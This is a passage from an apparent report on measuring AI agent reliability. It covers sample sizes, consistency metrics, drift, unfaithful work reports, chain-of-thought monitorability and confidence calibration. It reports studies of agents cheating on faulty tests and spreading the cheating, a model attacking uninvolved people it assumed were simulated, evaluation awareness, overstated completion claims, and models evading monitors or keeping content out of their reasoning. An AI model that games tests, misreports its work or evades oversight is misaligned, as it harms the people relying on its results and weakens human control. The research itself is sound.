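| 2% | 3 points | 240 |
| 3% | 2 points | 630 |
| 4% | 1 point | 2,700 |

Cho and Sun found the same pattern in simulations of their full method. Reducing the margin from five points to one raised the number of evaluations from 600 to 16,300 but did not change the share of tasks the AI could handle. On the harder financial questions, the best rule had an error rate of 1.48%, but 800 evaluations were never enough to approve it for a 5% limit. For a 10% limit, it was approved in 22 of 30 repetitions.

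They also prove that no method of choosing which answers to check can avoid this inverse-square growth. Suppose the same AI gives the same answers, with the same verifier scores, in two organisations, but its error rate by the experts' standards is just below the limit in one and just above it in the other. Running the AI more often can't show which is which, because only the experts' judgements differ. A better AI does need fewer checks. An agent with an error rate of 1% can be approved after a few hundred checks or fewer, while an agent at 4% may also meet the limit but be too expensive to test.

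### What an average success rate leaves out

Two agents with the same success rate can differ in ways that matter for delegation. Suppose one agent always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 90% chance of solving each task. Over five attempts at each task, the first agent gets 90% of tasks right every time, and the second only 59%. The organisation can learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent, but the second may fail on any task. But running a task twice can expose only the second agent's errors.

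Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure such differences with twelve metrics in four groups, adapted from safety engineering:

- Consistency is how far repeated runs agree in their results, their steps and their cost. For results, each task scores (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36, and five failures also score 1.
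- Robustness compares success under normal conditions with success when tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the instruction.
- Predictability covers calibration, and whether the agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm that could do. It stays out of the overall average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would otherwise score well.

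They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 open-ended tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. Each model attempted every task five times, with the setting that controls randomness at zero where the model allowed it.

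Over the two years, accuracy rose far more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Models often failed tasks that they had solved in another run. They handled broken tools well, but many were still sensitive to reworded requests. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. Greater capability did not bring greater consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, a results page for the same project, lists one agent with 74.7% accuracy and a score of 0.64 for consistent results, and another with 20.0% accuracy and a score of 0.72. Much of the second agent's score comes from failing the same tasks each time, so consistency is useful only alongside accuracy.

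These results describe patterns across models better than they describe any particular agent. An agent that succeeds in five out of five runs could still have a failure rate as high as 45% on that task, at 95% confidence. The project tried only one software setup per benchmark and used a language model to judge safety. The newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have successors whose reliability may differ.

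*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends similar measures for agents in finance. It keeps the measures separate and calls for setting a minimum result for each before the runs begin, so that an organisation can't look at several scores and then choose a standard that the agent happens to meet.

### When the tasks or the agent change

A change in the mix of tasks can raise the error rate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent is wrong on 1% of easy tasks and 11% of hard ones. When 90% of tasks are easy, its overall error rate is 2%. If half the tasks become hard, the rate rises to 6%, and an approval for a 5% limit no longer holds. Separate samples for easy and hard tasks would reveal the problem in advance, but each would need at least 59 clean results of its own.

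Changes to the agent also make old evidence less useful. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim applies only to the exact configuration an organisation tested. They would retest any affected parts after a change to the model, instructions, tools or workflow. The organisation may not know about every change, because a supplier can update a model without changing its name.

Zhang and Esposito used 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026 to estimate the interviewing agent's rate of critical failures, adjusting for differences between reviewers. The estimated rate was 2.8% in late March, 6.3% in early May and 2.5% in August. The cause of the changes is uncertain, because the company had updated the agent in April and more of the interviews were for software jobs. A company with a 5% limit could have approved the agent in March, and the agent would have been over the limit six weeks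 later.

Quality also shifted between recorded updates. They estimate that uncertainty about the agent's current quality takes about five weeks to grow as large as the biggest change they saw around any update. This figure is imprecise and depends on a few sudden shifts. If evidence stayed useful for only five weeks, an organisation would need to release work on a large scale within that time to recover the cost of 5,000 evaluations.

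Zhang and Esposito derive a rule for how often to repeat the checks. Let *c* be the cost of checking a batch, *q* the speed at which quality drifts, κ the cost of acting on an outdated estimate, and *h* the number of weeks between batches. If each batch is large enough to be precise, the weekly cost that depends on *h* is about

*c*/*h* + κ*qh*/2,

which is lowest when *h* = √(2*c*/(κ*q*)). If quality drifts four times as fast, the organisation should check twice as often.

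The comparison works only if the reviewers' standards stay comparable. A stricter reviewer joined the interviewing project in May, and the raw scores then suggested almost no improvement over the whole period. Zhang and Esposito could adjust for the difference between reviewers because two people had scored parts of the same batches. After adjustment, quality rose by 0.53 standard deviations. This was consistent with the company's support records, in which complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to other technical complaints.

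Checking a small random sample of released work can reveal a large rise in an agent's error rate. If the rate jumps from 1% to 10%, checking 20 results a week gives an 88% chance of finding at least one error in the first week. A rise from 1% to 2% could go unnoticed for months with the same sample.

### Disasters too rare to sample

Sampling is least helpful for the failures people fear most. If an agent deletes a live database in one run out of 200, there is a 22% chance that 299 test runs would show no deletions, and the organisation should still expect about five in the next thousand runs.

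Rabanser and colleagues cite two targets from safety engineering. The strictest level of an industrial safety standard requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, and US aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An organisation would need about 300,000 runs without a dangerous failure to support the first target by trials alone. The second would take about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous operation by one machine.

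Engineers can look for rare failures by making conditions worse than normal. Pan and colleagues suggest tests with corrupted data, hostile inputs and injected errors. From such tests, engineers can learn that a disaster is possible and how it starts, but they can't easily estimate how often it will happen in ordinary use. That uncertainty is one more reason for the engineer not to let the agent delete the old database.

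### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. A larger sample doesn't solve this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how the agent behaves in tests, and the decision to leave work unchecked depends on how it behaves outside them.

There is evidence that this affects current models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. Anthropic linked a suspicion of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether the suspicion made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The figure is therefore a reason to doubt test results, but it isn't enough to correct them.

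A model can also wrongly believe that real people are part of a test. In July 2026, during a security evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

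An organisation can reduce the problem by sampling real work at random after the runs have finished, so that the agent can't tell during a run whether anyone will check the result. This is fairly easy for written answers, which can wait for an expert. It is harder for operations, because a test database may differ from a live one in ways the agent can notice. Watching the agent on live systems helps, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

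### Errors that spread between agents

The sample-size formulas treat each task as a separate trial. That assumption can fail badly when agents read one another's work, as *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one automatic test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. They were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test anyway.

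When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An organisation that tested these agents one at a time would have had no reason to expect the 94% rate.

Catching cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in the networks from 30% to 12% after three rounds, but were much less effective in teams once the record showed a cheat as accepted.

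The percentages don't predict how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because every problem had a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating didn't always carry over from one problem to the next, since none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem.

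When an organisation runs agents in teams, errors can cluster within a team, so a thousand checked results may contain much less information than a thousand independent ones. A standard approximation divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of results from each team and ρ is the correlation between them. With 16 results per team and a correlation of 0.5, a thousand results contain about as much information as 118 independent ones. It is safer to test whole teams under the conditions they will work in, and to count teams instead of individual results.

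Release rules can add to the problem if other agents see what has passed, because an AI verifier that approves one wrong answer may then lead to more. Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see.

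## Can an agent's account of its own work be believed?

Few organisations can check every run in full, so the person who set the task often has little to go on besides the work report. The report can mislead by including a false claim or by leaving out something the reader needed to know. If the agent in the database migration writes that it copied every record when it missed a table, the engineer can find the error by counting the records. But if the agent switched off a validation rule and never mentions it, the engineer has no claim to check and no particular reason to ask. Several research groups measured both problems in 2026, almost entirely in coding agents, which write and change software.

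### How often reports contain unsupported claims

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The researchers picked 500 sessions at random, took one report from each session that had one, and removed reports that fell outside the study or that they couldn't classify. One researcher compared the claims in each remaining report with the records of the agent's work up to that point, and another verified the judgements.

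A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went further than the records could support. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) had at least one unfaithful claim: 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more.

This doesn't mean that 37% of the work was bad. An unsupported claim can turn out to be true, and a report with one wrong count may otherwise be accurate. The real share could also be higher, because the researchers couldn't settle some claims from the records and didn't count those as unfaithful.

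To see what goes wrong, they also collected claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. They sorted 339 of these claims into four categories, with some in more than one.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent wrote "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had sent the changes to the wrong copy of the project. |
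| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent wrote "All clean" on the strength of a line which recorded only that a code checker had run. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent player, though nothing it had observed singled out that component. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent described a new fix as live and healthy, but the health check was for the previous version. |

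These shares describe errors that a user noticed and the agent conceded. Errors that nobody caught may have a different mix.

In many of the cases the agent had done real work, which makes the false claim harder to spot. One developer reported that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. After a restart the same errors came back, because the routine the new code called threw away every database instruction. Anyone reading the trace would have seen that the agent made the edit, but checking its claim about the tables meant running the program.

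Once a user objected, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The median was 5.6 minutes, and a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the user's reading and thinking between turns, so they understate how much of the user's time was spent. Users also expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, although some of that dissatisfaction was probably with the broken software rather than the agent's report.

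Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, looked specifically at agents' claims to have finished. They asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, and compared 61 of the final reports with the records. In nine reports (15%), the agent claimed a completion that the records contradicted. All nine were claims of success, and the records contradicted none of the reports in which an agent admitted partial failure. The 15% rate is lower than Yang and colleagues' 37% partly because it counts only contradicted claims of completion, not every claim that went beyond its evidence.

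Sixty-one reports are too few to be conclusive, but the asymmetry is plausible. Yang and colleagues cite other researchers' suggestion that current training rewards correct code and the appearance of completion more than accurate reporting. If so, an agent has little to gain from inventing a failure. A reviewer with limited time would do better to check an agent's claims that work is finished than its admissions that it couldn't get something to work.

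An agent's claim that its work is finished can mislead even when the evidence behind it is genuine. In AgentSWE, agents could test their work on a few sample cases before handing it over. Eleven of the runs that built a new agent from scratch ended with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on those samples, but the agents they delivered averaged 9.9 on cases the builder had not seen. One builder had written its two sample cases into the program, so it could have reported its score truthfully and still delivered something that didn't work.

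### Using software to check the claims

Checking claims against a trace is slow for a person, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. It picks out the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the records, and returns a judgement with the evidence for it. It uses the team's four categories as a guide to what to look for. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

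They scored both methods by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of alarms that are right) with recall *R* (the share of unfaithful claims that set off an alarm):

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

FaithDetector's precision was 90.93% and its recall 86.98%, which gives an F1 of 88.91% for unfaithful claims. For faithful claims the equivalent figure was 97.21%. The average of the two, called macro-F1, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline. The test covered 2,356 claims, and the published rates correspond to these counts:

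| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Unfaithful claims missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 |
| Plain request to the same model | 289 | 195 | 78 |

About one claim in five was unfaithful before any check, compared with one in thirty among the claims that FaithDetector let through. This is a large improvement for a check that takes no human time, but an organisation would still want a person to review any claim that an important decision depends on. The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations could share errors with the detector, so the real gain may be smaller. They also haven't tested the detector on private company systems.

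Some of the false alarms are matters of judgement. In one case, an agent wrote that installing a package had generated a file. The file had not existed before the installation, and the installation succeeded, so the annotators accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never checked whether the file was there.

Another automatic check did much worse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, also worked with SWE-chat. When simple matching rules couldn't place a claim, they used a smaller and older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to decide whether the log supported it. They then judged 99 of those claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model had accepted 67% of them, and the human reader accepted 36%. One rejected claim was "All tests pass", which the agent wrote after searching through the test files without running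 any. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. An organisation that buys or builds such a checker should do the same comparison before relying on it.

Yang and colleagues also warn that if developers use an imperfect detector in training, an agent may learn to evade it instead of reporting more accurately. And if an agent is penalized only for false claims, its safest option is to report very little.

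### What reports leave out

Omissions are harder to measure, because the researcher has to decide what the report should have contained. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, avoid drawing up such a list. Their method, CtxGap, tests how much a reader can learn from the report compared with the full trace:

1. A coding agent works on a known bug in an open-source project in four stages: investigating, fixing, testing, and assessing the remaining risk. After each stage the researchers save the trace and all the agent's reports so far.
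2. A language model picks facts out of the trace, such as a failed attempt, a decision or a remaining risk. It writes a question about each fact, with a reference answer.
3. A reader, also a language model, answers the same questions several times over, each time from different material.
4. A judge model gives each answer full, half or no credit.

Across 37 tasks and 4,799 questions, the results were:

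| What the reader had | Score |
|---|---|
| A structured summary only | 45.2% |
| All the agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything that appeared in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full trace | 92.7% |

The high score for the full trace is expected because the questions came from it and the researchers dropped the few that couldn't be answered from it. The 40.7-point drop from the trace to the reports is more informative. The terminal output was nearly four times as long as the reports and closed about half of that gap.

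Many details in a trace don't matter to a supervisor, so Xu and colleagues had two models label a sample of the questions by whether the answer would matter. On the 125 questions that both considered relevant, the reader scored 55.3% from the reports and 91.4% from the full trace. The gap also remained when the work was good. For 30 bugs that hidden tests confirmed the agent had fixed, the reader scored 34.8 points lower from the final reports than from the full trace.

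In one of those traces, the agent was working on Django, a widely used tool for building websites. It found that on some sites, a person who changed their password and then visited from another device could get a server error instead of a normal logout. The agent never mentioned this in its progress reports, so the owner of such a site would have had no warning.

When the researchers put the questions to the agent itself, it scored 93.6%, so the missing information was still available. A supervisor can recover a great deal of it by asking specific questions before accepting the work, though it is hard to know what to ask about. Useful questions include what failed, what the agent worked around and under what conditions the fix would break.

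### Why mentioning an event was not enough

Xu and colleagues found that having the agent mention everything important does very little to help. Two people examined 195 facts that the reader had failed to recover from the reports. They estimated that 55% to 59% of the shortfall came from facts that the reports mentioned without enough detail, and 34% to 42% from facts that the reports left out.

In one example, the agent wrote two test scripts. The first captured the settings that a program passed to a database tool, and the second ran the whole connection with and without a password. The report mentioned a test with a fake database tool but didn't identify the scripts or explain what each one did, so a reader could tell that some testing took place but not what it covered.

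The researchers then added bare mentions to the reports in 99 such cases. The reader's score fell by 0.2 points, which is no detectable effect. When they added evidence from the trace instead, the score was 18.9 points higher than with the mention alone. That figure overstates the benefit of adding evidence, because they chose the evidence with the reference answers in view, so the result for bare mentions is more reliable. A sentence such as "I also tested the database connection" doesn't include the test's conditions or outcome, so a reader can't use it to answer questions about either.

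A bare mention may be more useful to a person who can reply to the agent, because they can ask about it. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. So how often an agent discloses an obstacle depends partly on its instructions, and the newest model does not necessarily disclose the most.

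Better writing also helps, up to a point. When Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the reports at about the same total length, with access to the full trace, the reader's score rose from 67.2% to about 75.5%. In a separate experiment, they kept the original reports and appended a summary. An ordinary summary barely changed the score, from 51.2% to 51.8%. A longer summary, aimed at the kinds of fact that reports had tended to leave out, raised it to 68.6% but added about 5,700 characters, or two to three pages, of reading.

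### Reports that follow the plan instead of the work

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured omission more directly, in 5,851 SWE-chat sessions with 355,942 tool calls. The average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. A model that tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone scored about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These figures sound worse than they are, because the method links each claim to at most one action. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so a typical report could have covered 7% of the actions at best. Readers also don't want a list of every file the agent opened. Coverage differed by only 1.6 percentage points between sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's code and sessions where they didn't, so a sparse report is not much of a warning sign.

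The researchers also compared each report with the plan the agent had stated earlier. Agents dropped about 28% of their planned steps on average. Across 2,327 sessions, the further a run departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the actions in the log, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation comes from the way they measured it, because a report can't match the plan better than it matches the log if the log contains every planned step in order. The runs that departed furthest from their plans are therefore better evidence, and their reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the log.

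The comparison uses six broad types of action and only a handful of claims per report, so it can't show that any particular report was false. But it does give the engineer a reason to check whether the agent skipped a step it had planned, such as comparing the contents of the two customer databases, because the report may not reflect the change.

All of these studies cover coding, where each edit and test result leaves a record to compare with the agent's report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for other material, but one collection of computer-use sessions had recorded the agent's actions and none of its prose. The 37% figure therefore can't be assumed to apply to a literature review or a change to a company's accounts. In the clinic study, a claim like "I found no other relevant studies" would be hard to judge even with a complete trace.

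### What the written reasoning adds

Some of what a report leaves out may appear in the agent's written reasoning, such as its doubts about the blank marketing-consent fields.

The argument for reading this text as a safeguard dates mainly from 2025. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models which "think" in human language offer an unusual opportunity, because a monitor can check their reasoning for an intention to misbehave. They expected such monitoring to miss some misbehaviour and warned that the opportunity might not last. *Monitoring Monitorability* supported the argument with experiments in which monitors that read the reasoning outperformed monitors that saw only the actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported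 that models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring, because models that lack this control will find it harder to keep something out of their reasoning.

By the end of 2026, there was evidence that models' written reasoning could become less useful for monitoring them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that contribute to this: solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and controlling the content of the reasoning on request. Models that predict text better after their initial training, or that have certain design changes, can do more without writing. Later reinforcement learning, and training on text from other models, can increase control over the reasoning. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become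 more intelligent. They also call the two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, since a model that could work silently may still write out its reasoning.

AISI's testers saw the same trend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that some of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening "faster than we anticipated". A Chinese press account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In simulations, recent models were better than earlier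 ones at evading monitors.

The tests of control used explicit instructions, so they show what models can do but not how often they do it in ordinary work. The trend may also be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and monitoring improved in all three. But only a developer can add this stage, and a customer would have to take the developer's word that it had worked.

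Many customers can't read the reasoning anyway. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of suppliers' documentation, OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text. Anthropic can return the full text or a summary, but several of its most capable models omit the reasoning by default. Only 11.5% of the SWE-chat sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any separate reasoning text, and that text was typically 40 characters long. A summary of the reasoning is also a second machine-written account, and it can leave things out just as the report can.

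*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring as a chain of five conditions, all of which have to hold. One of them is that the monitor catches the harm, which can fail because the monitor is weak. Someone deciding whether to accept a piece of work should therefore check any doubts the agent expressed in its reasoning, but should not check less because it expressed none. For example, if the agent wrote that it was guessing about the consent field, the engineer should check that field.

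### What a good report contains

Yang and colleagues propose that every claim of completion should identify the exact version of the work it refers to, the conditions under which the agent checked it, the record that supports it, and whatever remains unverified. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plug-in using a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plug-in would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. A faithful report would have said that the plug-in passed a test with the stand-in and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program.

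For the clinic study and the database migration, a report on these lines might contain the following.

| Claim | Evidence to attach | Failures and untested parts to list |
|---|---|---|
| "I copied all the records, and the row counts match." | The command that counted the rows, with its output for every table in both databases | The agent did not compare the contents of the fields, switched off a validation rule, and never tested the backup. |
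| "Reminders cut missed appointments by 18%." | The script, the data file it used, and the output with the figure | The agent left out patients with no mobile number, and tried five other models that gave smaller effects. |
| "Eleven earlier studies agree." | A link to each study and the passage that gives its result | Two searches ended in an error, and the agent read four of the studies only in summary. |

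Each claim here links to a command, a file or a source that someone can open. A reader who doubts the 18% can open the script instead of searching the whole trace. Making checks easier in this way raises the detection parameter α in Huang and colleagues' model. The links should lead to the original output, preferably in a log that the agent can't edit, because an agent that misdescribes a result could also misquote it. In Yang and colleagues' "All clean" case, showing the checker's output beside the claim would have exposed the problem.

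Claims about outcomes need more care than claims about actions. A link to the edit is enough to support "I edited the file", but for "the bug is gone", Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend a link to the action that verified it. They suggest that software could mark any claimed outcome that has no such action in the log. They would also show the reader which planned steps have no matching action, which would reveal skipped work even if the agent didn't disclose it.

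The agent should report failures and untested parts in as much detail as successes. "Some validation issues came up" is the kind of bare mention that didn't help readers in Xu and colleagues' experiment. "The postcode rule rejected 312 records, so I switched it off and copied the records unchanged" gives the engineer something to act on. When the agent later corrects a claim, it should name the claim it is replacing and update every document that repeats it. Other people and agents may continue the work from the report without looking at the trace, so an error missed on the first reading may never be caught.

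Reports like these take longer to read, and not every claim deserves the effort. Yang and colleagues advise reviewers to concentrate on the claims that determine what they accept, use or build on. A wrong count in a progress note may do no harm, but a wrong statement about which database is live could lead someone to delete the only good copy. The proposals are sensible inferences from cases that went wrong, but nobody has tested whether people who receive such reports make better decisions.

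An organisation that compares agents can at least avoid rewarding inaccurate reports. Yang and colleagues suggest marking the report separately from the work, and testing the marking scheme on three versions of the report: one that overstates the result, one that is accurate, and one so hedged that it withdraws claims the agent had good evidence for. The mark for the work should be the same all three times, and the accurate report should score highest.

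## Can an agent tell when it is likely to be wrong?

An accurate account of the work doesn't establish that the result is right. The agent in the clinic study might report its method faithfully without knowing how close 18% is to the true effect. If it could attach a reliable confidence to each result, the analyst could release the high-confidence results and spend the time checking the rest. Its confidence would have to be calibrated and higher for good work than for bad. Most agents that researchers tested in 2026 overstated their chances of success, and their ability to tell good work from bad varied widely.

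### Scoring stated confidence

Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks, states its confidence in each, and an expert then checks them all.

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40 | 39 | 97.5% |
| 97% | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| 90% | 20 | 8 | 40% |

This invented agent ranks its work well but is overconfident at every level. Three standard measures separate the two properties.

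Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and success rate, weighted by the number of tasks at each level. Here it is

0.40 × 0.015 + 0.40 × 0.17 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.174,

so the agent's numbers are about 17 points too high on average.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. This agent scores 0.82, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

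The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A lower score is better, and both poor calibration and poor ranking raise it. The agent scores 0.183. It would have scored 0.166 if it had stated its overall success rate of 79% every time, but its AUROC would then have been only 0.5.

Overconfidence of this kind is easy to correct. The organisation can read 99% as 97.5%, 97% as 80% and 90% as 40%. The calibration error then falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.122, while the AUROC stays at 0.82 because the order of the confidence levels hasn't changed. Converting the numbers this way can't help if an agent gives its successes and failures the same number.

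### When is confidence high enough to skip a check?

Suppose a check takes one hour and catches every error, and an error that nobody catches costs 20 hours. If the work is right with probability *p*, releasing it unchecked costs 20 × (1 − *p*) hours on average. Checking pays when that is more than one hour, which means when *p* is below 95%. For a check that costs *c* and an error that costs *L*, the rule is to check when

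*p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

If the check catches only 56% of errors, like the worker in the earlier example, it achieves less and pays only below about 91%.

The rule needs the true probability, and an overconfident agent supplies the wrong one. Work that the agent reports at 97% looks safe to release. If such work succeeds only 80% of the time, releasing it saves one hour and causes an expected loss of four. Over the 100 tasks in the table, the costs are:

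| Policy | Results checked | Errors released | Total cost in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0 | 21 | 420 |
| Release if stated confidence is at least 95% | 20 | 9 | 200 |
| Check everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Release if the observed success rate at that level is at least 95% | 60 | 1 | 80 |

Relying on the agent's stated confidence costs twice as much as ignoring it and checking everything. Using the same confidence figures after correction saves a fifth of the checking cost. But the correction needs evidence, and 39 successes out of 40 are not enough, because by the earlier calculation a sample with one error must contain at least 93 results to support an error rate below 5%.

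### How confident are agents, and how often are they right?

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 difficult programming tasks to agents based on three leading models of the time. They then asked a second agent, based on the same model, how likely each finished piece of code was to be correct. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each, and required them to state their confidence in every answer. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical problems in geometric analysis and forecast its chance of solving each one.

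| Model | Work | Mean stated confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Finished code | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Finished code | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Finished code | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Financial questions | 98% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Financial questions | 92% | 89% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open mathematical problems | 62% | 10% |

GPT-5.6 Sol comes close to the agent in the 97% example. It gave all 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more, so an organisation to which the figures above apply would have released nearly everything, at an expected loss of about 3.4 hours per answer. Claude Fable 5 was nearly calibrated when it received only the relevant documents. When Sánchez hid those documents among many others, its confidence fell to 88% and its success rate to about 81%, so the gap between the two widened. These figures may overstate the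 overconfidence, because the grading program sometimes rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, such as a differently written date. In a provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers given at 80% confidence or more fell from 72% to about half.

The model's forecasts for the mathematical problems were poor as probabilities, but they ranked the problems better than chance. Khaitan and colleagues counted 87 problems after removing those that were already solved or badly stated, and the model solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The AUROC was 0.71, and the model solved 24% of the 17 problems with a forecast of at least 75%, compared with 7% of the others. With only nine successes, some of which shared a method of proof, the forecasts' true ranking ability could be much better or worse than this. The selection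 of problems also exaggerates the overconfidence, because the model kept only those it rated at 50% or more, which favours problems whose difficulty it had underestimated.

The coding agents could barely tell their successes from their failures. When they judged finished work, their AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was slightly higher, at 0.53 to 0.64, when Kaddour and colleagues asked before any code existed. The differences are small enough to be chance, but all three models did better beforehand. One possible explanation is that plausible code distracts a reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, the forecast was 45% beforehand because the agent wasn't sure of the exact setting it needed, then rose to 82% once there was a neat-looking patch to read, though the patch failed. The reviewing agents could read code but not run it, so an agent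 with good tests might do better.

Smaller models tend to be worse at predicting whether they will succeed. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on command-line tasks. The forecasts were 13 points too high for GLM-5.2, a large model, and 38 points too high for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark, the models lowered their forecasts, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew by two or three points.

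### Why confidence halfway through says little

An organisation would save time and computing costs if it could stop failing runs early. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested whether an agent's stated confidence makes this possible. They used agents based on five open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The agents could search the web and read pages, and they stated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. Each model attempted each question eight times, with questions drawn from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, and Humanity's Last Exam.

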